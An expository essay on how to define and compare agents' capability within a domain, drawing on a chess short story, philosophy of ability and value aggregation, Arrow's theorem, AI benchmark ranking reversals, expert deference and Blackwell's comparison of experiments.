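# What it means for one agent to be more capable than another within a domain

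## The claim that one agent is better than another at something

To say that one chess player, doctor or computer program is better than another is to claim that the first would reliably achieve more under the same conditions. People often agree on such claims, but it is harder to say exactly what they mean, because almost every skill has several parts, and someone who is better at one part may be worse at another. Chess is a convenient test case because its games have definite results and its players write down their moves.

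*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, is about a dispute over this claim. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, considers himself "top tier" at chess, although most of his neighbours would name a Mr. Neumann as the local champion. When Mr. Assi, a visiting International Master, offers everyone a game, Humman puts his own chances at 40 per cent. A young woman called Tessa finds that this would require an Elo rating (a number that uses past results to predict future scores) of 2330, against Assi's 2400. She offers Humman three-to-one odds on himself, which would be a very good bet if he believed his estimate, and he declines. Assi then beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman proposes that they form a team, since each could cover the other's weaknesses, but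 Assi refuses and tells him that in chess one player can be "just better than another". Humman later complains to Tessa, citing a theorem about trade to argue that Assi would gain from his help. The conversation turns to AI, and tiny flying robots kill them both while Humman is explaining that no machine could be truly smarter than a person.

Many readers who commented on the story found Humman a caricature. One, a chess player, complained that the chess was wrong too, because Humman is surprised that Assi castles early, which every beginner learns to do. Others answered that people who work on AI make similar arguments. Another commenter thought that differences of style do matter among equals, and that Humman's mistake was to place himself near the top.

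Chess ability consists of many skills. A player may know openings deeply but mishandle endgames, or may be quick to spot a fork (one piece attacking two at once) but slow to sense danger to the king. To rank players from best to worst, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts, and different weights can reverse the order. A single ranking also hides each player's strengths and weaknesses, which may be what a team captain, or a pupil looking for an endgame coach, most wants to know.

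Philosophers of language have studied the same difficulty in ordinary words. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call an adjective multidimensional if its application depends on several underlying respects. "Healthy" is their main example, since a person can have a strong heart and bad joints. A rule that combines the separate rankings into an overall one is an aggregation function, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden think it likely that a context will often allow more than one such rule. The title of a related paper, Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, points to a further obstacle. Minutes on a clock can't simply be added to a trainer's ranking of pupils by "positional sense", because the ranking has no unit. The technology writer Kevin Kelly draws a sweeping conclusion about minds from premises like these. He writes, as quoted in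 The New Atlantis, that intelligence is not a single dimension, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

Tessa grants that chess skill is not a single quantity inside a player's head, but she replies that players who are good at one part of chess tend to be good at the others. Somebody who has played more than Humman, and who learns faster from each game, will probably be better at both forks and skewers (attacks through one piece to another behind it). If so, most ways of weighting the parts will rank most pairs of players in the same order, and the choice of weights matters only for pairs in which each player is better at different things. Whether a given pair is like this is a question of fact, and knowing that skill has many parts does not settle it.

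### Agents, domains and conditions

An agent is anything that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a person, a team, a program, or an AI model together with its harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a task. The same model in a different harness is a different agent, and may do better or worse.

A domain is a set of tasks with stated conditions and a way to tell better outcomes from worse. Yudkowsky's shorter definition in *Superintelligent*, a "class of problems", leaves out the conditions (the rules, the time allowed, the tools, the opponents), and many disputes about who is better depend on them. Chess, for example, is a family of domains. In classical chess the players have hours; in blitz they have a few minutes; in Chess960 the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings far less useful.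 When two players are close in strength, one may be better at classical chess and the other at blitz. A commenter on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* points out that these three forms have different "best" players at the very top, but adds that the visiting master would beat the whole club, including Humman, at any time limit.

Humman admits that Assi is much faster, but says speed matters only under "very artificial conditions", because in real life both players have time to think. But a game with an hour on the clock is no more natural than a game with five minutes. Each is a different domain, and someone who says "better at chess" without giving the time limit leaves the listener to assume one. Outside games, the missing conditions are harder to guess. A participant in the forum discussion *Superhuman isn't well specified* says that whether a machine is superhuman is sometimes clear-cut,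 as in chess, and recommends asking narrower questions in other cases.

Peers are practitioners of the same domain who know enough to judge one another's work, even if they aren't equally skilled. A club player can often tell that a master's plan was good even if he couldn't have found it himself, though there is a limit to how far above his own level he can judge.

### Performance and capability

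Performance is what an agent achieved on a given occasion. Capability, or ability, is what the agent would reliably achieve in the domain if it tried under the stated conditions. Humman confuses the two when he tries to refute ratings by reporting that he slept badly last week and then lost a game to a Mr. Chimzee, whom he usually beats. Tessa answers that he beats Chimzee about 75 per cent of the time, and that this figure already includes both men's bad nights. The loss is a single performance, and at that rate Humman should expect to lose about one game in four.

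The words "if it tried" also matter. Assi defended against Humman and passed up most chances to attack, so that the game would last long enough to teach Humman something. His moves therefore showed less than he could do. Humman had decided not to use his favourite opening, and afterwards counted this as a reason for his defeat. A claim that a player had unused ability can be true, as it is of Assi, or it can be an excuse, and a single game seldom shows which it is.

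Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what an ability requires beyond a single success. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, borrows an example from the jurist Tony Honoré, in which a typist who says she can type sixty words a minute means more than that she once did it by a fluke. On Jaster's account, an agent has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Which situations are relevant depends on what the speaker wants to know. Someone with a broken arm may still have the general ability to do a handstand, because his arm is sound in most of the situations that count towards it, but he lacks the specific ability to do one now. Ability here and now can also vary by degree, as with a pianist who has drunk too much coffee and plays a hard piece less well than an equally gifted colleague, or with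 Humman after a bad night.

Jaster separates two ways of being better. Reliability is how often the agent succeeds, and achievement is how good the result is. An archer's ability is mostly a matter of reliability and a pianist's mostly one of achievement, while a weather forecaster needs both. As a deliberately simple model Jaster proposes a weighted sum:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

Here SR is the overall success rate, R is the share of relevant attempts that succeed, A is the average quality of all those attempts, with failures counting as zero, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Suppose one forecaster is always right but so vague that each forecast scores only 0.4 out of 1 for quality, which gives R = 1 and A = 0.4. A rival is right eight times in ten, and its correct forecasts score 0.9 each, which gives R = 0.8 and A = 0.72. With both weights set to 1, the rival leads by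 1.52 to 1.40. If the weight on R is doubled, the vague forecaster leads by 2.40 to 2.32, even though neither forecaster's performance has changed.

Comparing agents by their average performance is itself a choice. Jaster notes that people sometimes judge agents by their best performance, and that they may judge emergency doctors by their worst, preferring the doctor who loses the fewest patients to the one with the highest number of complete recoveries.

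### Asymmetry, transitivity and completeness

A ranking needs a relation, "is better than", that has certain formal properties, but it does not have to come from a formula. Three players from the story, Neumann, Humman and Chimzee, are enough to illustrate these properties.

Asymmetry means that if Neumann is better than Humman, then Humman is not better than Neumann. "Has beaten" is not asymmetric, since Humman and Chimzee have each beaten the other. "Would score more than half the points over a long series of games" is asymmetric, because two players cannot both score more than half. This is a reason to read "better" as a statement about long-run results under fixed conditions rather than about any one game.

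Transitivity means that if Neumann is better than Humman, and Humman is better than Chimzee, then Neumann is better than Chimzee. Arithmetic does not guarantee this. Neumann might tend to beat Humman, and Humman to beat Chimzee, while Chimzee tends to beat Neumann because Chimzee's style happens to trouble Neumann. Tessa claims only that comparisons between clearly unequal players are "mostly transitive most of the time". She says that this did not have to be true, and that people learned it from the results of chess games.

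Completeness means that, for any two players, either the first is at least as good as the second, or the second is at least as good as the first, or both, in which case they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes this condition as A≽B or B≽A, where A≽B means that A is at least as good as B. Its current entry is about preferences, which it treats as subjective, unlike the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. A claim about chess ability is meant impersonally, but the formal conditions are the same.

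A ranking is partial, rather than complete, if it leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose, using invented marks, that the three men play both slow and fast chess.

| Player | Slow chess | Fast chess | Total, equal weights | Total, fast chess counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann | 9 | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Humman | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Chimzee | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

A cautious rule would count one player as better than another only if he has higher marks in both columns. This rule places Neumann above Humman and Chimzee but doesn't rank those two against each other, so the ranking is partial. Adding up the marks ranks all three, but the order of Humman and Chimzee depends on how the columns are weighted. Neumann comes first under any positive weights. Humman's doctrine of different strengths fairly describes him and Chimzee, but not him and Neumann, who is ahead of him in both columns.

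A partial ranking is often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of preferences that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need a complete ordering. A captain filling one place in a team can choose Neumann without comparing the other two.

Some philosophers hold that neither member of an open pair is at least as good as the other, so completeness fails. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards the view that the comparison is vague. They imagine that Bill has excellent joints and a mediocre heart, and compare him with a long series of possible versions of Suzy. Her joints are always somewhat worse than his, but her heart is slightly better in each version than in the one before. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is at least as healthy, yet no single step seems to make the difference. Blurred boundaries like this are typical of vague words such as "bald"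 and "heap". If the comparison is vague in this way, there is an answer for every pair, but ordinary usage may not settle which answer it is.

In competitive chess, the claim that one player is better than another is much less vague, because the rules combine a player's skills into one result. Nobody has to decide how to weigh endgame skill against opening skill, since each counts for as much as it contributes to winning, drawing or losing. Someone still has to choose the time limit and the opponents. Medicine and research have no such built-in scoring, so people who disagree about who is better are often disagreeing about how much weight each skill should get.

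### What the claim means, how anyone could know it, and how far it extends

Humman switches between three disputes as each becomes uncomfortable. When he says that a player's brain contains no single number, he is arguing about what "better" means. Defining "better" by results or by the quality of moves would answer him, whether or not such a number exists.

Humman is arguing about evidence when he asks how Assi can conclude so much "on the basis of one game that you happened to win". He is partly right, since one game is weak evidence when players are close in ability. But Assi had also watched Humman build defences that looked solid at the time, with no apparent picture of the board five or fifteen moves later. Humman could not see this about himself, and thought the outcome was open until he lost his last rook. A weaker player may therefore be a poor judge of how much weaker he is, and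 need other evidence, such as a long run of results or the opinion of people who can follow the moves. When Humman tells Tessa that she cannot judge the matter because she is not a top-tier player, she replies that working out whether players can be compared at all is a different skill from forking a king and queen.

The last dispute is about how far the claim extends beyond chess. Assi limits his claim to chess and says that Humman must know a great many things that Assi does not. Tessa goes further and argues from gaps between chess players to gaps between minds in general. Yudkowsky himself accepts part of Humman's premise on this point. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares answer "No", then observe that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, although humans far outstrip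 chimpanzees. Kelly starts from the same premise and concludes that "smarter than humans" means nothing. His conclusion does not follow from the premise alone, since an agent that is ahead on every dimension comes out ahead under any positive weights, as Neumann does in the table. Whether any mind is ahead of another in this way across many domains is an empirical question, and a victory at chess is evidence about only one domain.

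## Definitions of "more capable within a domain"

In domains without built-in scoring like that of chess, people must choose how to judge from a list of results which of two agents is more capable. In the invented example below, three agents attempt the same five tasks many times under the same conditions. The figures are their typical marks out of ten.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
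|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.6 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7.2 |

"More capable" could mean that one agent dominates the other, has a higher weighted average score, does better on most tasks, or wins when the two compete. The choice of definition matters little when comparing A with B, but a great deal when comparing A with C.

### Dominance

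One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If A dominates B, we can accept that A is more capable without deciding how much any task matters. Philosophers call the principle behind this Strong Pareto. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend it for value in general, arguing that if one thing is better than another in some respect and worse in none, it is better overall. They think any systematic account of how the parts of value relate to overall value has to start with this principle.

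Dominance does not rank A against C, or B against C. A single exception prevents a dominance ranking, and exceptions become more likely as the list of tasks grows. For example, a club player who has spent years on one obscure opening may know it better than the world champion. If knowledge of that opening counts as a task, the champion does not dominate the club player.

### Weighted averages

To compare A and C, one can give each task a weight, multiply the marks by the weights, add them up and divide by the total weight:

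average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₅s₅) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

Here s₁ is the mark on task 1, w₁ is its weight, and so on. With equal weights, A leads C by 7.8 to 7.2. C scores five more marks than A in total on tasks 1, 3 and 5, and A scores eight more than C on tasks 2 and 4. C therefore overtakes A if tasks 1, 3 and 5 each count more than 1.6 times as much as task 2 or task 4. If they count double, C leads by about 7.9 to 7.6.

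A stays ahead of B under any positive weights, just as Neumann stayed ahead of Humman. Conversely, an agent that leads under every set of positive weights must dominate its rival, so different weights can lead people to rank two agents differently only when neither dominates the other. Even then, people may agree on the order. If everyone who knew the domain agreed that no task deserved more than one and a half times the weight of another, they would all place A above C, whatever weights they preferred within that limit.

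Averaging also makes sense only if the sizes of the marks mean something. Hedden and Nebel distinguish three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so any numbers in the same order would do equally well. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also allows comparisons between differences, and a ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well. Suppose the marks on task 2 show only that A did best, B came next and C did worst. Replacing 8, 7 and 4 with 7.1, 7 and 6.9 would then keep the same information, but it would give C the higher average, by 7.78 to 7.62. Interval marks are safer because moving the zero adds the same amount to everyone's mark, but changing the unit on one task has the same effect as changing its weight.

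Hedden and Nebel see two obvious ways to handle a mix of tasks with ordinal marks, which only give an order, and tasks with richer ones. One can reduce every task to an order, which discards information, or invent numbers for the ordinal tasks, which is arbitrary. This problem arises in practice with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers test AI models. The forum post *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends putting more effort into benchmarks with "fairly natural scales".

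A leads C by 6 to 4 if only the worst mark counts, as it may for Jaster's emergency doctors, but C leads by 10 to 9 if only the best mark counts.

### Doing better on most tasks

C does better than A on three of the five tasks. "C is better at most of these tasks" and "A is better on average" are both true, because A wins by larger margins. Counting tasks uses only the order of the agents on each task, so it avoids the trouble with scales but ignores the size of the differences. C would still lead by three tasks to two if it scored zero on tasks 2 and 4.

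If agents are compared by their average rank across tasks, the order of two agents can depend on whether a third is included. When only A and C take part, C comes first on three tasks and second on two, so C leads with an average rank of 1.4 to A's 1.6 (lower is better). When B is added, A's average stays at 1.6, because B is worse than A on every task. But C falls to third on tasks 2 and 4, which raises its average to 1.8. A now leads C, although neither has performed any differently.

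The same thing happens with real AI models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined results from HELM MMLU, which tests language models on 57 subjects. They ranked the models separately by accuracy, response time and output length, using these three measures in place of the tasks above, and then averaged the ranks. When they added Llama-2 to fifteen more accurate models in high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus dropped from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, which it had previously outranked. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. Comparing models two at a time, by counting the measures on which each does better, avoids these reversals but can produce cycles, which they found in 51 subjects.

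### Winning head to head

Under the head-to-head definition, one player is more capable than another if the first would score more than half the points in a long series of games between them under fixed conditions. Nobody has to grade the quality of play, which matters when the players are better than any available judge. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that asking grandmasters to grade a chess program's moves would have worked for decades but would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. People now rank chess programs by having them play one another.

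The format of a contest can still decide the winner. If A and C each performed at their usual level and met on one task drawn at random, C would win three times in five. If they had to complete all five tasks and add up their marks, A would win every time, by 39 to 36. The organiser who chooses the format in effect chooses how to weight the tasks, perhaps without noticing. Chess players have some influence on the weighting, since part of their skill is steering the game towards positions that suit them.

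Outside games and sports, many agents never compete directly. Two surgeons do not operate against each other, and comparing their results on similar patients again requires choosing between averages and counts. A head-to-head result also covers only one pair of agents, so the winner may still score worse than the loser against other opponents.

### What people want from an agent, and what they can do with it

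In 2016, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed turning a weak policy (a rule that assigns an action to each input) into a stronger one by applying it many times. To do this, he needed a definition of "better". For example, a program that cannot answer whether salt or sugar dissolves more readily in water may still give the correct amount of each that dissolves in a litre. Someone can ask it those two easier questions and compare the answers, and this procedure is a better policy than the program alone.

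Christiano ranks policy A at least as high as policy B if "we are at least as happy" with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. This resembles dominance, with situations in place of tasks and satisfaction in place of marks, so it leaves many pairs unranked. One reader suggested averaging over the situations that people expect, but conceded that this would be a much weaker condition. Another noted that the worse of two policies might improve more under Christiano's procedure, so the ordering does not show which policy is the better starting point.

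The ordering also depends on who "we" are. A quiz contestant who loses nothing by a wrong answer will prefer a program that always guesses to one that admits when it does not know, while a pharmacist will probably prefer the one that admits it. If the ordering required everybody to be at least as happy with the more capable program, it would rank very few pairs. The ordering also mixes ability with aims, since people may be unhappy with a very able program because it is good at something they don't want done. Christiano had reason to accept this, because he was trying to specify how an AI system should behave. To use his ordering as a measure of capability, one has to fix the preferences first, for example as those of somebody who cares only about winning the game, and the ordering then amounts to dominance again.

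David Johnston, also writing about AI safety, compares systems by what a person can do with them. He defines system X as at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y instead, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster. This is still a kind of dominance, but each agent is now a team of a person and a system.

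A more able system can be less effective for the person using it. Johnston imagines a highly intelligent system that always pursues the same goal, whatever its owner asks for. It might achieve that goal very well and still be nearly useless to anyone who wanted something else. A pocket calculator can do very little by itself, but it may save an accountant more time than a much more able program that keeps misinterpreting her instructions.

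A system's effectiveness may change while the system stays the same. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet allowed its owner to sort collections of pictures too large for anybody to sort by hand. Free tools now do this better, so having AlexNet no longer gives anyone an advantage. Johnston therefore suggests fixing a date, so that the person without the system may use any other technology and knowledge available in, say, 2022. He would like to test pairs of people and AI systems on sets of tasks with a time limit, but expects the tests would have to be fairly short and simple.

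### From infrahuman to optimal

Other definitions compare an agent with a fixed group, usually humans. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, has a scale that compares AI systems with the people who build or operate them. The table summarises the steps in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, with Arbital's examples.

| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The system can do nothing that its operators cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a human master |
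| Infrahuman | It is clearly weaker but finds some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | It wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally good humans | Computer chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Computer chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice does not improve its play | Computer chess in about 2016 |
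| Strongly superhuman | It is far above the human level, or wins in ways that humans fail to understand | Arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Computer checkers in 2007 |

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces that a weaker player receives at the start. Arbital quotes masters who had believed they were one or two stones short of perfect play. After playing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, they thought the gap was more like three or four.

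The chess dates are rough. The 2016 date rests on an impression from web searches that people had stopped talking about "advanced chess", in which humans and programs play as partners, and the Arbital page asks for a better source. The human opponent also changes from a master in 1986 to a strong amateur in 1991, so the examples do not measure progress against one standard.

The steps need not come in this order. A program that plays noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) perfectly is optimal but not superhuman, because people can learn perfect play with a little practice and will then always draw against it. In more complex games, a program may be strongly superhuman but not efficient. Its play might shock masters but still include occasional moves that they can see are wrong, so their advice would improve it.

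These exceptions arise partly because the scale combines several definitions. "Strictly infrahuman" is close to dominance by the human, "superhuman" concerns head-to-head results, "efficient" concerns the value of advice, and "optimal" compares the system with perfect play. An agent can advance on one of these measures without advancing on the others. A forum note, *At what point is Ai judged to have "superhuman performance"*, adds a stage between ordinary superhuman play and complete superiority, in which the system beats people in normal games but they can still win by finding and exploiting its flaws. Its example is a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

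Arbital recommends avoiding the term "human-level" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, as if a system roughly as good as a person at conversation would also be roughly as good at arithmetic. The term is also easy to confuse with general intelligence, although programs have reached or passed the human level in many narrow domains without being generally intelligent.

### What "superhuman" leaves unsaid

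The word "superhuman" clearly applies to present-day chess programs, which are far stronger than any human player. It applied less clearly to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, so it did not meet Arbital's condition of always winning. Its estimated rating of about 2850 would make it roughly equal to the best human players of recent years.

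In other domains the answer depends on which humans are in the comparison. In 2017 researchers at Stanford compared CheXNet, a program that looks for signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists. It did better than three of them and worse than the fourth, though four is a very small sample. Since very few people are radiologists, CheXNet was almost certainly better at this task than 99 per cent of humanity. But a hospital choosing whom to trust with its X-rays would care about the comparison with specialists, and might care most about the radiologist who beat the program. The comparison group can also change over time, and it isn't obvious whether a program becomes superhuman when the only person who could beat it retires.

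Jaster describes something similar in ordinary talk about abilities. Someone who has driven only once or twice can truly say that she can drive when a friend wants a car moved across an empty car park, and truly say that she can't when the car has to cross a crowded city. She has the same degree of skill in both cases but is held to a different standard. "Superhuman" also requires a standard, and speakers who do not state one may seem to disagree when they are talking about different things.

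Which agent is more capable also depends on how much effort each may use. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles on which ordinary people recruited online averaged about 64 per cent. The model attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5. By score alone, o3 beat the average person. With a spending limit of $5 a puzzle, o3 would have been a different agent, and the score from 1,024 attempts does not show how well that agent would have done.

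Restrictions on the task matter for the same reason. OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2 beat a leading professional team in 2019, but both sides could choose only from a small selection of the game's characters. The win showed that the program was very strong in that restricted version. Persuasion is harder to specify than any game. A test of persuasion has to specify whether the aim is to change an opinion or an action, how firmly people held the opinion beforehand, whether the persuader may read about them first, and whether they know they are talking to a machine. A program could be better than any human under one set of conditions and worse than most under another.

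### Why no single definition is enough

The disagreement between the definitions has a mathematical basis. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining voters' preferences. Tasks can play the part of voters, each "voting" for the agents in the order of their marks. If there are at least three agents and two tasks, and the rule uses only these orders, it cannot meet all of the following conditions:

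- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- It places one agent above another whenever the first does better on every task.
- Its verdict on two agents does not depend on how any other agent does.
- No single task decides every comparison.

Dominance avoids contradiction by leaving pairs such as A and C unranked. This makes it the safest basis for claiming that one agent is better, but also the least often available. Counting tasks ranks such pairs and is useful when the marks show only an order, but the resulting comparisons may form a cycle. Averaging ranks prevents cycles but lets B affect the order of A and C.

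The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average, because the average uses the size of the marks as well as their order. An employer who knows roughly what mix of work to expect can use that mix to set the weights, but the marks must be comparable across tasks. Head-to-head results are most useful where agents compete with each other, but they too can form cycles, and they depend on the format and the opponents. Christiano's and Johnston's definitions identify which system somebody would rather have, which may not be the more capable one.

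How often these problems arise depends on the scores. If the agents rank in the same order on every task, there is no conflict to resolve. Gordienko and colleagues studied a weaker condition, that the AI models can be arranged in one order so that scores on each measure rise to a single peak and then fall. When this holds, ranking one model above another if it scores higher on most measures gives a consistent ranking. The condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested.

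## When one agent has reason to defer to another

In everyday life, people usually judge who is better at something by noticing whose judgement others accept, rather than by comparing averages. A junior doctor who is unsure about a scan asks one colleague rather than another, and club chess players stop arguing about a position when a visiting master gives his opinion. To defer is to adopt another agent's judgement in place of one's own because of who made it. This practice suggests another definition of capability, by which A is more capable than B in a domain if informed peers would take A's judgement over B's.

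The deference account does not require a list of tasks or agreed weights. Colleagues who would consult A rather than B about a difficult patient have already weighed A's experience against A's carelessness, even if none of them could state the weights they used. This is an advantage in medicine and research, which have no built-in scoring system like that of chess.

### Do peers defer because A is better?

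Suppose everyone in Humman's club takes Neumann's advice over Humman's. They may do so because Neumann understands the game better, but if the deference account is a definition, he is better only in the sense that they take his advice. This has strange results. If the members quarrelled with Neumann and began to consult Humman instead, Humman would become the better player, even though neither man played any differently. Similarly, a convincing fraud would be a good doctor for as long as his colleagues deferred to him.

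A defender of the account can reply that these peers are not properly informed. But if "informed" peers are those who know which agent is better, the definition is circular. If they are people who have seen a fair number of games, the definition is not circular, but they can still be wrong, for example after a lucky run. Peers who knew every result and understood every move would always defer to the better player, but only because they could already tell from the results or the moves who was better.

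Deference therefore works better as evidence of capability than as a definition of it. Chess players and surgeons can succeed or fail whatever their colleagues think. In a few domains, such as setting fashions, deference is part of the outcome, because someone who wants to set fashions succeeds when others follow.

How strongly deference indicates greater capability depends on why people defer. A junior doctor may follow a consultant because the hospital requires it, and would do the same if the consultant were incompetent. Nine club members may consult Neumann only because a tenth recommended him, so their choices add little evidence to the tenth's. Finding out whether practitioners actually follow the best performers requires observation.

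### Who counts as informed

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) separates the question of how good an advisor's judgement is from the question of what to do with the advice once that is settled. He offers no substantive answer to the first question because it depends so much on the domain. For example, the evidence that someone is a good dentist is unlike the evidence that someone is a good mathematician or a reliable gossip.

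Elga does rule out one method of deciding who is the better judge. Suppose Humman lists fifty positions about which he and Assi disagreed, marks his own opinion as correct in most of them, and concludes that he is the better judge. He has used the judgement he is supposed to be testing to mark the test. Elga thinks that anyone who gives their own opinion extra weight against an equal's could reach the same absurd conclusion. He argues that if you and a friend have the same evidence, and you consider the friend as good as you at assessing it, you should think the two of you are equally likely to be right when you disagree. Philosophers call such a friend an "epistemic peer", which is narrower than "peer" in the sense of a fellow practitioner, who may be much better or worse than you.

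In practice, people must first decide who their equals are, and they may be bad at it. In *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, a dissertation on why good judges of this are hard to find, Betts (2023) observes that philosophers present their answers to idealised cases as though people ought to apply them to real disagreements. So to count as informed, a peer needs some check other than his own opinion, such as results or cases in which the truth later came out.

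### An example with two answers

Two players, A and B, look at chess positions in which one side is winning, and White and Black are equally likely to be that side. A names the winning side correctly 80 per cent of the time, and B does so 60 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so whether A is wrong about a position has no bearing on whether B is. Out of 100 positions, they should on average get these results:

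| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 48 | 32 |
| **A wrong** | 12 | 8 |

A and B disagree about 44 positions, and A is right about 32 of those. When they disagree, A is therefore right with probability 32/44, or about 0.73, so B should follow A. By always doing so, B raises his success rate from 60 to 80 per cent. A has no reason to change her answer to B's, but she can still learn from his opinion. If he agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises from 0.8 to 48/56, or about 0.86.

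Against several players like B, A can lose the argument. The odds that A is right are 4 to 1, and each independent B who disagrees multiplies them by 2/3, because a B is wrong two times for every three times he is right. Against three B's who all give the opposite answer, the odds are

4 × (2/3)³ = 32/27

and A is right with probability 0.54. Against four, the odds fall to 64/81 and the probability to 0.44. Everyone should then side with the four. "Defer to A rather than B" does not imply "defer to A rather than any number of B's".

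The calculation is valid only if the agents err independently. If the four B's learned the same mistaken rule from the same book and always give the same answer, they count as one B, and A is right with probability 0.73.

We can use the same numbers to estimate how well a weak judge can rank two much stronger players. Suppose a third player, C, is right 90 per cent of the time, and B tries to rank C against A by comparing their answers with his own. When A and C disagree, C is right about 69 per cent of the time, but B is wrong so often that he sides with C only about 54 per cent of the time. He would need roughly 25 times as many positions as somebody with an answer key to collect equally strong evidence that C is better. This estimate assumes that B's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If A and B tend to make the same mistakes, B may rank A above C however many positions he studies.

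B can find out more easily by letting A and C play a long match and counting the wins. He can also ask A, who is closer to C's level and may readily admit that C is the stronger player. Such a chain of deference can reach players far above the first judge's level, but only if each judge in it is reliable. The chain ends when nobody is strong enough to judge the best player, as happened when chess programs surpassed the grandmasters who had graded them.

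### When one source is better for every decision

A source that is right more often is not always more useful. The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision. He called such sources "experiments", meaning any procedure whose result depends on the truth, which includes an advisor's stated opinion.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used an existing definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if, whatever the available actions and their losses, its user can achieve any expected loss that the other allows. He compared this with a second condition, that someone who has the result of the first experiment can imitate the other by adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the truth. This condition does not mention decisions. He proved that it implies that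 the first experiment is more informative, and he proved the converse where there are only two possible truths. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a general proof that the methods of comparison are equivalent.

A and B meet the condition. Somebody who has A's answer can roll a die and reverse the answer on a five or a six. The result is right with probability

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6

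which is exactly as good as B's answer. So anything a person could achieve with B's opinion alone, he could achieve with A's.

A bet that wins £1 if White is winning and loses £2 if Black is winning is worth accepting only if White's chance is above two-thirds. If A says "White", the chance is 0.8, so a person who hears this can accept and expect to gain 40p. If B says "White", the chance is only 0.6, so the person should decline. With stakes of £1 each way, both opinions are useful, but A's is worth more. If the bet wins £1 and loses £5, neither opinion is strong enough to justify accepting, so the two are worth the same.

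QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent test, based on how far each source moves its user's probabilities. A's answer moves the probability of White from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, while B's moves it only to 0.6 or 0.4. Both pairs average 0.5, but A's is more spread out.

The theorem compares each source on its own, so these results hold whether or not B actually copies A. But copying matters a great deal to someone who can consult both. If B took A's answers and reversed a third of them at random, his opinion would add nothing for anyone who already had hers, and a hundred such imitators who disagreed with A would give no reason to doubt her. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, their two opinions together are more informative than A's alone. Blackwell also showed that replacing a source with one that can imitate it can improve,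 but never worsens, any combination with other independent sources. A panel that can replace B with A should therefore do so, provided that A does not just repeat another member's opinion.

Many pairs of sources remain unranked. Suppose that half the patients at a clinic have a disease. One doctor correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of the patients who have it and 80 per cent of those who don't. A second doctor never gives a false alarm but detects only 30 per cent of cases, so she diagnoses 65 per cent of all patients correctly. If operating on a sick patient does as much good as operating on a healthy one does harm, the first doctor's advice is more useful. If the harm is nine times as great as the good, the second doctor's advice is more useful. When the first doctor diagnoses the disease, there is still a 20 per cent chance that the patient is healthy, which is too high to justify the operation.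 When the second doctor does, there is no such chance. Neither doctor's opinions can be turned into the other's by adding noise. A hospital therefore has reason to defer to the first doctor on some decisions and the second on others, even though the first is right more often.

### Deferring to an expert's probabilities

Advisors often give probabilities rather than plain answers. Elga, adapting an idea from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, counts someone as an expert for you on a topic if, for any claim H about that topic,

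P(H | the expert's probability for H is x) = x

where P is your own probability. If the weather forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, and you learn this, you think so too.

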